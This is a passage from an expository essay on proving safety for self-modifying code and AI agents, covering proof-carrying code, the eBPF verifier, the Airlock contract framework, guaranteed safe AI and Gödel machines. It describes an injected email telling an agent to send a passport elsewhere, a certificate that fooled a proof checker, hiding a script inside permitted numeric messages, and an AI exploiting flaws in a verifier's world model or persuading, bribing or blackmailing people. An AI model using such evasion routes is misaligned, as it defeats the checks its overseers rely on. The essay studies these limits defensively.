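For the repaired heater, an analyser could track the lowest and highest values of k. The range starts as 70 to 70. Each pass might lower k, so the range becomes 69 to 70, then 68 to 70, and so on until it reaches 0 to 70 and stops growing. The analyser has found the bound in the invariant without help. For the faulty version, the range reaches 0, the next subtraction gives 255, and the range becomes 0 to 255. The analyser then warns that the heater might come on at 85 degrees.

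Some warnings will be false. The technician's routine, for example, writes 90 into line 2 only while the heater is unplugged. An analyser that tracks the number and the plug separately would still flag the routine, because it cannot rule out 90 occurring while the heater is plugged in. By Rice's theorem, any sound analyser that always gives an answer must reject some safe programs.

The analyser itself may also contain errors. To address this, researchers wrote an analyser for self-modifying machine code in Rocq and proved it correct there. It automatically establishes memory safety, which means roughly that a program reads and writes only where it should, and it has handled several of the example programs from Cai and colleagues. Memory safety is a much weaker property than the one Myreen proved for his compilers, which is that they produce the right answer and finish.

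Newer tools can express self-modification, but the published examples are still modest. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) presents a logic, implemented in 10,000 lines of HOL Light, in which a program can change anything in memory, including itself. Its case studies, taken from Amazon's cryptographic library s2n-bignum, show that the logic can handle large assembly programs, but the paper notes that such libraries may not modify their own code at all.

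*Smocq* (Buzzetti, June 2026) extends a Rocq-based tool for analysing machine code to handle programs that change only part of an instruction, as the heater does. Buzzetti verified a toy program and sketched a proof for a realistic hot patcher, which repairs running software. He describes the extension as the first solution with a small trusted base for real code of this kind. That claim depends on what counts as real code, because Myreen's logic already describes instructions one byte at a time.

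### When nobody can describe the rewrites

Each of these proofs depends on a description of the code that may appear. For the heater, it is a number from 0 to 70 at a known place in a known instruction. For Myreen's compiler, it is the two permitted forms of each jump and a fixed translation for every other instruction. The iterator's proof requires only that f meets its contract, but someone still has to establish that it does.

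Suppose the heater learns its threshold from experience, so that line 3 becomes "replace the number in line 2 with the output of the learning procedure". The proof now requires the output to be at most 70. If the learning procedure is a large neural network, there may be no practical way to prove this. But the engineer can change line 3 to use the smaller of the output and 70. The invariant then holds whatever the network has learned, so the engineer can prove it without analyzing the network.

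This repair is easy because the safe thresholds are the numbers up to 70. If the learner writes whole procedures and stores them in f, no similar operation turns an arbitrary procedure into the nearest safe one. We would need a proof that the learner will only ever write procedures that meet the contract for f, and an open-ended learner comes with no such guarantee. The obstacle here is that nobody can say in advance what the learner will write, rather than the fact that the code changes, which was the obstacle in the original external-storage argument.

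## Checking or confining new code before it runs

It is possible to prove properties of a system without knowing what code it will run in the future, provided that a fixed mechanism controls either whether new code runs or what it can affect. The system can check new code and run it only if it passes, or it can run any code but limit what that code can affect. In both cases the proof is about the check or the limit, so it can be finished before the new code exists.

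### Code that arrives with a proof

Some applications run faster if part of their code runs inside the operating-system kernel, but a fault there can crash the whole machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) designed a check called proof-carrying code, in which the kernel accepts code from an untrusted source only if it comes with a formal proof of its safety.

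The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy. It contains a precondition (what the kernel guarantees whenever it calls the code), the rules of inference that a proof may use, and a procedure that turns any program into a proof obligation, a formula whose proof guarantees that the program is safe. An exchange then has four steps:

1. The producer runs the procedure on the new code and obtains its obligation.
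2. The producer finds a proof of the obligation and sends it with the code.
3. The kernel runs the same procedure on the code it received, and so works out the obligation for itself.
4. A small checker confirms that the attached proof proves this obligation. If it does, the kernel runs the code without checking it again.

Suppose the heater controller with a store used this scheme, and its policy required every function to return "off" for readings of 70 or more. For a function that returns "on" below 65, the obligation is that no number from 70 upwards is below 65, which is easy to prove. If somebody changes the 65 to 90 in transit, the controller computes a different obligation, that no number from 70 upwards is below 90, which is false and so cannot be proved. Changing the 65 to 60 might also make the old proof fail, but if the proof still worked, the new function would be safe too. The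 controller therefore runs only functions that satisfy the policy, without needing a list of approved functions. A digital signature would give a much weaker guarantee, because it shows who sent the code, and people can sign unsafe programs too.

An example from Necula and Lee shows where the obligation comes from. A kernel keeps a table in which each entry has two eight-byte words, a tag followed by a data word. A user's code may read both words of its own entry, but may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. The following program adds 1 to the data word when the policy allows it. At the start, x is the address of the tag.

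```
1: a := x + 8
2: d := word at address x + 8
3: t := word at address a − 8
4: d := d + 1
5: if t = 0 then go to line 7
6: write d to address a
7: return
```

The procedure works backwards, collecting what must be true for the remaining lines to be safe. Line 7 requires nothing, and line 6 requires that the program may write to a. Because of the test in line 5, this matters only if t is not 0. Line 4 changes nothing relevant. Line 3 adds the requirement that the program may read address a − 8, and replaces t with the word stored there. Line 2 adds permission to read x + 8, and line 1 replaces a with x + 8. The obligation is that the precondition always implies:

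- the program may read x + 8 and x + 8 − 8;
- if the word at x + 8 − 8 is not 0, the program may write to x + 8.

The precondition already grants these permissions for x and x + 8, so the proof mainly has to show that x + 8 − 8 equals x. Because 64-bit arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴, this step assumes that x is a valid 64-bit number, which the precondition also guarantees. Checking the finished proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

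Necula and Lee proved that any program whose proof obligation can be proved never makes a forbidden read or write in their model of the processor. The kernel's owner has to trust that model, the policy and the checker, which was about five pages of C.

### Four packet filters

For their main experiment, Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters in assembly language. A packet filter is a short routine that inspects packets arriving from the network and selects the ones an application should receive. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, so that it always finishes. The policy also protected certain registers.

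| Filter | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

A simple theorem prover found each proof in five to ten seconds after its authors added some facts about arithmetic. The usual alternative at the time was the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), an interpreter that checks every memory access as the filter runs. The proof-carrying filters ran about ten times faster. After about 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on their network, filter 4 had saved as much time as it took to check its proof.

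These programs were unusually easy to prove safe because they had no loops. When Necula and Lee tried a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, they had to write the loop invariant by hand. They also warn that a proof can grow exponentially with the length of the program, and that no algorithm can find a proof in every case. A code producer who can't find a proof can add a run-time test to make the proof easier, as the engineer did by capping a neural network's output at 70.

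In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula doubted that people could write safety proofs for programs of realistic size. He was more hopeful about certifying compilers, which produce a proof along with the machine code. The source language already guarantees some properties, such as correct memory use, so the compiler only has to carry the reasons they hold over into its output.

### The Linux kernel's check

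The Linux kernel now accepts extensions in eBPF, a far more capable successor to BPF. The author of an extension doesn't normally supply a proof. When someone loads an extension, the eBPF verifier tries to establish that it uses memory safely and always finishes. If the verifier succeeds, a just-in-time compiler turns the extension into machine code.

The verifier must establish on its own, and quickly, that a program is safe, so it uses simple forms of abstract interpretation and rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts right after it and takes up at most 800 − u bytes, so it ends at byte 800 or earlier. But the verifier tracks the range of each number separately. Since the second record's start and length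 can each be anywhere from 0 to 800, the verifier calculates that the record might end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

Sun (2025) proposes a set of kernel changes in *bpf*, called BCF, that brings back attached proofs for cases like this. When the verifier cannot establish a condition, the kernel writes out that exact condition. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof, and a checker inside the kernel examines the result. According to Sun, such solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, while the checker has about 5,000. With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took just under three seconds to check.

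Other designs require different amounts of proof. ExoBPF attached general proofs to eBPF programs, but Keel's developers say the proofs became very large and the project ended. *VEP* (2025) requires programmers to annotate their source code, then verifies it outside the kernel so that the kernel only has to run a lightweight check. A proposal at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) would replace general proofs with a restricted certificate language designed for eBPF.

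### Errors in the check

If the check is unsound, unsafe code can pass it and run with the kernel's privileges. *SafeBPF* (2024) notes that the eBPF verifier has no formal specification and that it more than doubled in size in four years. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) says that nobody had comprehensively investigated whether the verifier's guarantees were sound, and that the verifier's code changes substantially with every release.

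Researchers have verified parts of the eBPF verifier. A tool called Agni takes the C code that the verifier uses to track numbers and translates it into logical formulas, then uses a solver to check that each calculated range includes every value that could occur. If the proof fails, Agni looks for a small program that exposes the mistake. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes its use on 16 versions of the kernel, and developers now run it in their routine tests of the verifier. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) covers a smaller piece, a new algorithm for working out which bits of a product are certain. Linux 6.18 includes this algorithm.

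The much smaller checker in BCF also had bugs. The Keel team found 13 while formalising it, including proof steps for which the checker accepted any conclusion the user wrote down. One faulty rule compared the products y × a and x × a by comparing y with x and checking the sign of a. That works for ordinary whole numbers, but the kernel's numbers have a fixed size. Signed eight-bit numbers, for example, run from −128 to 127. If y is 64, x is 0 and a is 2, the rule concludes that y × a is greater than x × a, but y × a wraps round from 128 to −128, which is less than 0.

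In the logic that the checker uses, one false statement is enough to prove anything. The team built a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepted as proof of any condition. Their replacement, Keel, rejects it. They proved in Lean that Keel accepts a certificate only if the condition holds, uses memory safely, and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. Keel also ran 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker. But the eBPF verifier still writes the conditions that Keel checks, so the verifier remains in the trusted base, because Keel would accept a valid proof of the wrong condition.

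### A heater that can run any function

Limiting what new code can do makes it unnecessary to check the code for some specifications. The heater controller with a store failed because the loaded function alone decided when the heater went on. A repaired controller obeys the function only while the water is certain to be below 80 degrees. As the water can be almost 10 degrees above the last reading, that means readings below 70:

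```
repeat forever:
    r := sensor reading
    if r < 70 then
        f := function now in the store
        a := f(r), or "off" if f gives no answer within 5 seconds
        if a = on then heater := on else heater := off
    else heater := off
```

The old invariant, "if the heater is on, the latest reading was below 70", holds again. A reading of 70 or more switches the heater off before any stored function runs. After a lower reading, the invariant is true whether the heater is on or off. This argument doesn't depend on f, so the proof holds for all 2¹⁰⁰ tables the store could contain, and for stored programs that nobody has written yet. The table that always returns "on" used to boil the water, but now it only makes the controller behave like the original four-line program.

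Without the timeout, a function that never returned would break the assumption that the water stays less than 10 degrees above the last reading. Suppose the heater warms the water by at most one degree per second, and the rest of the loop takes almost no time. Readings are then at most about five seconds apart, so the water rises by at most about five degrees between them.

The proof also assumes that f can affect the heater only through its answer. For example, f must not be able to disable the timer.

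A function that always returns "off" still leaves the water cold. An engineer could fix this by switching the heater on at every reading below 40, whatever f returns, and could prove that rule in the same way. Both rules are easy to enforce because the controller always has a safe action. More complicated machines often don't, such as an autopilot, which cannot safely switch off the engines whenever it receives a doubtful command.

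### Isolation and monitors

To make the assumption about f true, a designer has to keep stored code from accessing anything except the channel meant for its answer. Operating systems usually do this with the processor's memory protection, which stops one program from accessing another's memory. Software fault isolation edits the code instead. It can add an instruction before each write to overwrite the leading digits of the address, so that the write always lands inside the program's own region, whatever address the program calculated.

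Necula and Lee combined this method with proofs. They added run-time tests to their four packet filters and proved that the resulting code stayed within its memory region. These proofs were about as large and as quick to check as the earlier ones, but the filters without the run-time tests ran about 25% faster than those with them. The developers of seL4 proved isolation properties of a kernel that separates whole programs. A designer can also use isolation as a backup to a check. *SafeBPF* adds hardware-assisted isolation for eBPF extensions, so that a program the verifier wrongly accepts still cannot reach the rest of the kernel's memory.

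Isolation alone isn't enough for an agent that has to send messages and spend money. It also needs a monitor, such as Jilk's deontological governor, which is a program that examines each proposed action and decides whether to carry it out. Deciding which actions are safe is difficult. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, point out that a car crash is easy to recognise as unsafe, but it is much harder to list every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering leads to one.

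Their solution is to make the agent do this work, applying the idea of proof-carrying code to single actions. The agent runs inside an isolated program called the Airlock and can affect the world only through a fixed set of tools. Before each tool use, the Airlock generates the conditions that must hold for the action to respect an agreed contract, whatever response comes back from outside. The agent must supply a proof of these conditions, and the Airlock performs the action only if the proof is valid.

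In one example of the Airlock's use, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip. The contract sets a budget of 2,000 euros, allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send a passport only to the consulate. The agent then receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address. If the agent tries to obey, the Airlock blocks the message because the agent cannot prove that the recipient is the consulate. The Airlock does not need to recognise the email as an attack.

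Ciliberto and colleagues formalised the framework in Lean and proved that the contract holds throughout, for any agent and any sequence of requests. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's code, so it applies however often the agent rewrites itself, provided that the agent can't alter the Airlock. The theorem does assume that the contract describes the tools accurately. If a hotel could charge more than the maximum stated in a booking, the agent might exceed the budget even though every proof was correct.

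### Ways past the check

A check protects a system only if all new code has to go through it. Suppose the heater controller checks each function when the manufacturer uploads it, but a technician can also write to the store directly. The technician's function would then run unchecked. Someone might also replace a function after the check but before the controller runs it. The controller can avoid both problems by making a private copy of the function, checking the copy and running that same copy.

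The eBPF verifier checks an extension before the just-in-time compiler turns it into machine code, so a compiler bug could make a safe extension unsafe. Necula and Lee avoided this problem by proving that the machine code itself was safe.

New code that runs through an interpreter is easier to overlook. Many operating systems can prevent any area of memory from being writable and executable at once, which stops a program from writing new machine code and then running it. This rule would not protect the unguarded heater with a store, because replacing the stored function changes only data that the interpreter reads. To close this gap, a designer has to check whatever the interpreter reads or limit what the interpreter can do.

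*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes a skill as a text file, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads when it needs to do a particular job. Ordinary program analysis can work out what the scripts might do. But the language model also follows the text, so the text acts as a program in English, and no such analysis exists for it. A check that covered only the scripts would miss an instruction in the text to delete the user's files.

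Metere therefore leaves the model unverified and proposes analysing the scripts, attaching evidence that the agent's software rechecks at start-up, and blocking any tool call that needs a permission the skill didn't declare. Blocking these calls limits the kinds of action a skill can take, but not necessarily the harm it can do. A skill that declares permission to read files and use the network could still send a private file to a stranger.

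### Policies that are too weak and checks that are too strict

As the private file example shows, a check or monitor enforces only the policy it is given, and that policy may not cover the harm people fear. Necula and Lee's policy kept packet filters from damaging the kernel's memory, but a filter that silently discarded every packet its user needed would also have passed. The travel contract requires a recorded rating of 7, which a language model produces from photographs and reviews, so a bad hotel with flattering photographs could satisfy it. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcing a contract cannot fix one that specifies the wrong thing.

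A stronger policy usually makes proofs harder to find, so the check rejects more useful code. Any check that requires proofs will reject some programs that meet its specification. In practice these can be quite ordinary programs, such as the one with two records in one buffer, and even with BCF the kernel still rejected 109 of the 512 programs in Sun's collection.

A rejection may also do little to help the programmer fix the code. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) notes that the verifier's error message marks where verification stopped, which can be far from where the program lost a fact needed for the proof. Programmers then rearrange correct code until the verifier accepts it. An AI agent could try more rearrangements, and BCF can supply some of the missing arguments, but neither helps if nobody can find a proof.

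### Agents that exchange skills

In his 2026 essay *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala proposes that AI agents use proof-carrying code to learn from one another. An agent could acquire a skill quickly by copying a software module from another agent, but the module might be malicious or contain an honest mistake.

In Chlipala's proposal the seller attaches a proof, and the buyer checks it before installing the module. Agents could then trade improvements with competitors they have good reason to distrust. He describes three kinds of property that such a proof might establish:

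- **Functional correctness:** the module computes exactly what it should. This usually takes the most work to prove.
- **Isolation:** the module does not interfere with other parts of the system, for example by writing to their memory. Most early work on proof-carrying code aimed at this, and memory-safe programming languages can largely automate it.
- **Side-channel security:** the module does not leak secrets through its timing or other physical effects.

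Chlipala prefers proofs to sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running untrusted code. A sandbox can't establish that a module gives correct answers, and it typically doesn't prevent leaks through timing. When it detects a problem, it can often only halt the module, perhaps in the middle of an important job. Requiring a proof would reveal the problem before the buyer came to depend on the module, and the module wouldn't need monitoring afterwards.

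The advantages are real for modules with a clear specification, such as a sorting routine or an encryption library, and researchers have built prototypes for all three kinds of property. Chlipala warns that a proof of the wrong property can be worse than none, because it creates false confidence. His proposal also requires skills to be programs, but the skills Metere describes are partly English instructions to a language model. Nobody knows how to state, let alone prove, what a model will do after reading them. An agent that buys such a skill can check a proof about its scripts, but must rely on limits like the heater's guard or the Airlock for the rest.

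## Code that runs on machines outside the proof

A check on new code, or a limit on what it can affect, protects only the machines that have one. A system can send a script to a computer that runs whatever it receives, or instructions to a person who follows them. The proof about the system's own machine can be correct, and harm can still happen elsewhere. This is the strongest form of the external-storage argument because the code is never checked.

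### A heater that sends a message

Suppose the four-line heater controller gets a network connection so that it can report to a computer that manages the building:

```
repeat forever:
    r := sensor reading
    if r < 70 then heater := on else heater := off
    send "switch on the heater in tank 2" to the building computer
```

An engineer could prove that this program never changes its own text, loads code, writes to disk, or leaves its own heater on after a reading of 70 or more. But the water in tank 2 will still boil if the building computer carries out each message as a command and nothing else controls that tank's heater.

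The controller's message acts as a script only because the building computer runs it. If the computer only displayed messages, this one would have no effect unless a technician read it and carried out its instructions. The controller's memory is identical in all these cases, so no rule about that memory can distinguish them. The specification has to either limit what the controller sends or cover what happens to the message afterwards.

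Limiting the output is easier. Suppose the specification allows only whole numbers from 0 to 99. An engineer can prove that the controller follows this rule without knowing anything about the building computer, but if the controller can choose the numbers, it could still use them to send code. Each number carries about 6.6 bits, so 1,205 of them are enough to encode a 1,000-byte script, which takes about twenty minutes to send at one message per second. The building computer would have to decode the numbers and run the result, which is unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker who controlled that computer could arrange it.

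A stricter rule requires every message to be the latest reading. The controller could then signal only by heating the water, which is much slower. But an AI agent that writes emails or software can't work under a rule like this, because nobody can list in advance everything it may need to send.

The alternative is to add the building computer and tank 2 to the model and require that neither tank reaches 80 degrees. The engineer must then state what the building computer does with the message before the proof can continue past the line that sends it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction. Without a model of the world, people can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, although they often care about the outcomes.

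### Where the system ends

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property to prove. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) points out that writing E separately makes the assumptions about the environment explicit. For example, if S models a device driver, E might model the operating system.

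For a device driver, the boundary between S and E is well defined. An engineer can let E do anything the interface permits, including things no real operating system does, and still prove the property. Seshia and colleagues contrast this with a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. Cases like this led to their doubts about modelling an AI system's environment. Modelling is harder still when a human driver shares control with the car. Researchers have modelled such drivers as random processes or learned models from their behaviour, but a learned model's accuracy depends on the data and the features its designer chose.

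One of their proposals is to look for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the proof and that the system can monitor with little computation as it runs. The heater proof assumes that the water warms by less than 10 degrees between readings. The controller could compare successive readings and shut down after a rise of 10 degrees or more, although by then the water might already be too hot.

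Assumptions about a recipient are harder to monitor. The heater controller can't detect whether the building computer displays its messages or runs them. It could query the computer, but the reply might not match what the computer actually does. Unless something on the receiving machine enforces the assumption, the engineer has to add that machine's behaviour to the trusted base.

### A gate on every machine

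*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that receiving machines enforce compliance, using hardware that refuses to act without a proof. The chips that run AI would reject any program without a proof of compliance, and DNA synthesisers and drones would need a proof of safety before operating. Secure hardware would check each action against a formal specification, which the paper calls a provable contract, and further contracts would control who could change the specification.

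If the building computer required a proof that each command kept tank 2 below 80 degrees, it would reject the heater controller's message. But an older computer would still run the message, and a person can follow instructions without asking for a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for a global industry standard, starting with the most dangerous facilities, such as nuclear weapons sites and biohazard laboratories. They also want the contracts to stop small groups of people from causing a catastrophe, because an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail such groups.

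Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation they allow. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

The theorem guarantees a counterexample among the situations the axioms allow, but that counterexample may never occur in the real world. If the axioms leave out what the building computer does with messages, nobody can prove that tank 2 stays cool, even if the real computer only displays them. An engineer can add an axiom that the computer only displays messages, but then somebody has to find out whether that is true. A property that has no proof is also different from one whose proof nobody has found.

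### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that improves with more computation.

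The AI cannot act on the world directly, because the verifier has to approve its outputs. The guarantee doesn't depend on how developers produced the AI. Like the Airlock's guarantee, it still holds if the AI rewrites itself, as long as the verifier checks each output and the AI can't alter any of the three parts.

The world model must therefore be good enough, and it usually has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest listing each person's possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check them all. This approach suits claims that should hold whatever people do, such as the claim that nobody can log in without the right key.

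Listing possible behaviours works less well for messages to people. Suppose a technician can reach the switch for tank 2, and the model lets the technician do anything physically possible. The technician might boil the tank even if the controller sends nothing, so no controller can pass verification. A fairer specification would require only that a message make the worst outcome no worse than silence would. But in this model the worst outcome is the same either way, so even step-by-step instructions for boiling the tank would pass. A verifier can distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones only if the model describes how the technician responds to them, which listing behaviours was meant to avoid.

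Dalrymple and colleagues also show how a guarantee can allow for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per minute, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year.

They suggest approving some systems for a limited period, after which the system must pass verification again or move to a safe state. This helps most if somebody compares the model with the world in the meantime, because repeating the same proof with the same model does not reduce ε. It is also hard to know ε, especially when the AI searches for plans that the verifier will accept, because the search may favour plans that exploit the model's mistakes. Similarly, an agent that keeps submitting proofs may find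 a fault that two checkers share.

### Is the world too complicated?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that a world model only moves the problem, because developers must then convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather they worked directly on threat modelling, by listing possible dangers and asking why each would or wouldn't cause harm. He maintains a widely used software-testing library and likes formal verification, but thinks some of its advocates overstate what it can do.

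Existing practice supports his doubts. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered faults in the program itself, but not the physical landing or even a failed transistor in the rover's computer. Self-driving cars use verified components too, but no manufacturer can prove that its cars will never crash.

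Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model only weakens the guarantee. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points are fair, although a guarantee may become too weak to be useful.

They also reply that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a safety proof needs a model that is accurate for every plan the verifier might approve, whereas an attacker's model only has to be accurate enough for one. People might also be unable to understand or check the AI's own model.

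Yampolskiy quotes another objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on current physics may become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This seems a minor worry for machines on Earth, where current theories are extremely accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues would also require the system to stay within conditions where those theories hold. They acknowledge that even perfect physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

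Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools to analyse. This limit matters less for a scheme that checks only outputs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect to avoid it by using AI to turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code would match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

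### Safe DNA and listed pathogens

The sharpest disagreement is about machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro write that molecular design software would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, and that the machines would not run without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says this requires something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, a leading simulation covered twenty minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may take years to cause harm.

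Defenders of guaranteed safe AI complain that critics attack a claim the proposals don't make. Dalrymple and colleagues list some easier goals, including a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its software could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers wouldn't need to model a human body to prove that the comparison works. They would still have to trust the list, because the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from it.

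The complaint is only partly justified. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes both the narrow claim and a much broader one. Another example in the paper is an AI that uses a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. Critics of that example, and of Tegmark and Omohundro's wording, are responding to claims made in the proposals.

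Defenders also reply that engineers can design new machines with verification in mind instead of verifying existing ones. This is a good answer when the aim is to protect a machine from attack, but a proof that the machine won't harm others also depends on how those other machines behave. Suppose a program sends ordinary queries to a database on somebody else's computer, and a certain sequence of them triggers an undiscovered bug. No message contains anything that looks like code, and the designer could control every line of the program without learning about the bug. To rule out the damage, a proof would need an accurate model of the other computer, including its bugs, or a guarantee from its owner that no sequence of queries can harm it.

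The following claims need increasingly demanding models:

| Claim | What the proof has to model | Can people prove it now? |
|---|---|---|
| A controller sends only its latest reading | The controller's program and processor | Yes |
| An agent sends a passport only to the consulate's address | The software that sends messages | Yes, if the address on record is right |
| A synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list | Its screening software, and the hardware if someone might bypass the software | The software part, yes |
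| A drone never hits anyone | Sensors, motors, weather and everyone nearby | Only for a simplified model of these |
| A DNA sequence is harmless to humans | Human biology and the ways people might use the sequence | No |
| No message ever leads a reader to do harm | Every possible reader and how they respond | No, unless the system can send almost nothing |

The claims people can currently prove are about outputs, permissions and software interfaces. For example, the travel agent's Airlock could guarantee where the passport went, but not what the consulate's staff did with it.

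### Guaranteed safe AI in 2026

ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying gatekeeper.

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained why he had since stopped the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for it. General AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities. He wanted to concentrate on the mathematical tools, and his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems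 and air traffic control.

*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, confirms that £18 million meant for the specialised AI went to the tools instead. Its author, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will concentrate first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people aboard. That result concerns resistance to intruders, which is much easier to specify than safe flight.

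The plan still includes physical systems such as energy networks and medical devices, with guarantees relative to a formal model. While such a system runs, a monitor would check whether observations still fit the model. Ammann also lists a problem critics had raised about how someone who receives a proof can know that it describes the machine in front of them. A customer using a chatbot on a distant server has no simple way to check this.

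Researchers are also trying to learn world models from data in a form people can verify. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents this as a vision, though it cites partial results, including learned models whose error people can measure. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that errors in a model can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated. Accurate predictions alone are not enough, because a model of the water tank trained only on readings below 70 might predict them all correctly and still be wrong about what happens at 80.

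## Why a system cannot simply prove its successor trustworthy

In most of the schemes described so far, a person or a fixed checker approves new code. An AI system that improves itself without outside help has to approve its own successor, meaning the later version of itself or the separate system that will take over its decisions. If it accepts only successors that it can prove safe, it is limited by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The difficulty arises even if the successor is an exact copy, so it isn't caused by the successor's complexity.

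### A machine that waits for a proof

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. (Several current coding agents borrow the name but use tests instead of proofs.) It starts with three parts:

- a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be quite poor at first;
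- a set of axioms, which describe the hardware, the starting program, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function that scores how well the machine will do over the rest of its life;
- a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites and for proofs about them.

The program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, because a program can print its own text. While the problem solver works, the proof searcher runs alongside it:

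1. The searcher writes a candidate rewrite into a reserved area of memory and builds a proof line by line. Each line must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of inference, or record something the machine has just observed in its own memory.
2. A checking instruction tests whether the last line is a target theorem. This is a statement that switching to the candidate at a certain time t gives higher utility than continuing with the present program.
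3. If it is, and there is still time before t, the machine waits until t and hands control to the candidate. The candidate may then replace the problem solver, the axioms or the searcher itself.

The searcher tries programs that generate proofs, and gives each program w a share of the running time equal to a probability P(w) fixed in advance. If w would find a proof in f steps, the search takes at most about f/P(w) steps. For a program of 100 instructions, each chosen from two equally likely possibilities, 1/P(w) is 2¹⁰⁰, so the search could take about 10³⁰ times as long as w alone. Schmidhuber argues that this delay need not last, because the searcher is part of the code that the machine can improve.

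### What the optimality theorem assumes

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", meaning that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find something else. A target theorem compares switching with not switching. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the utility of not switching already accounts for every better rewrite it might find later.

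This claim is narrower than the name suggests. It does not guarantee that the new program is the best possible one, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Schmidhuber accepts that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never prove any target theorem.

The theorem assumes that someone can write the utility function as a formula and that the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction. The axioms also have to be true of the real machine and its surroundings, so they belong in the trusted base. For example, an axiom that the water in a tank never rises above 75 degrees may be consistent with all the others, but if it is false, a machine that relied on it could prove that a dangerous rewrite was beneficial.

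People often asked Schmidhuber what prevents later rewrites from doing damage, since the first one may replace the proof searcher. He replied that the machine makes the first rewrite only if it has proved that the rewrite is good for all the later ones it leads to. That proof must therefore cover rewrites that nobody has thought of yet. If the new program also rewrites itself only when it has a proof, the machine may have no information about those later rewrites except that some proof will support each of them.

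### Löb's theorem

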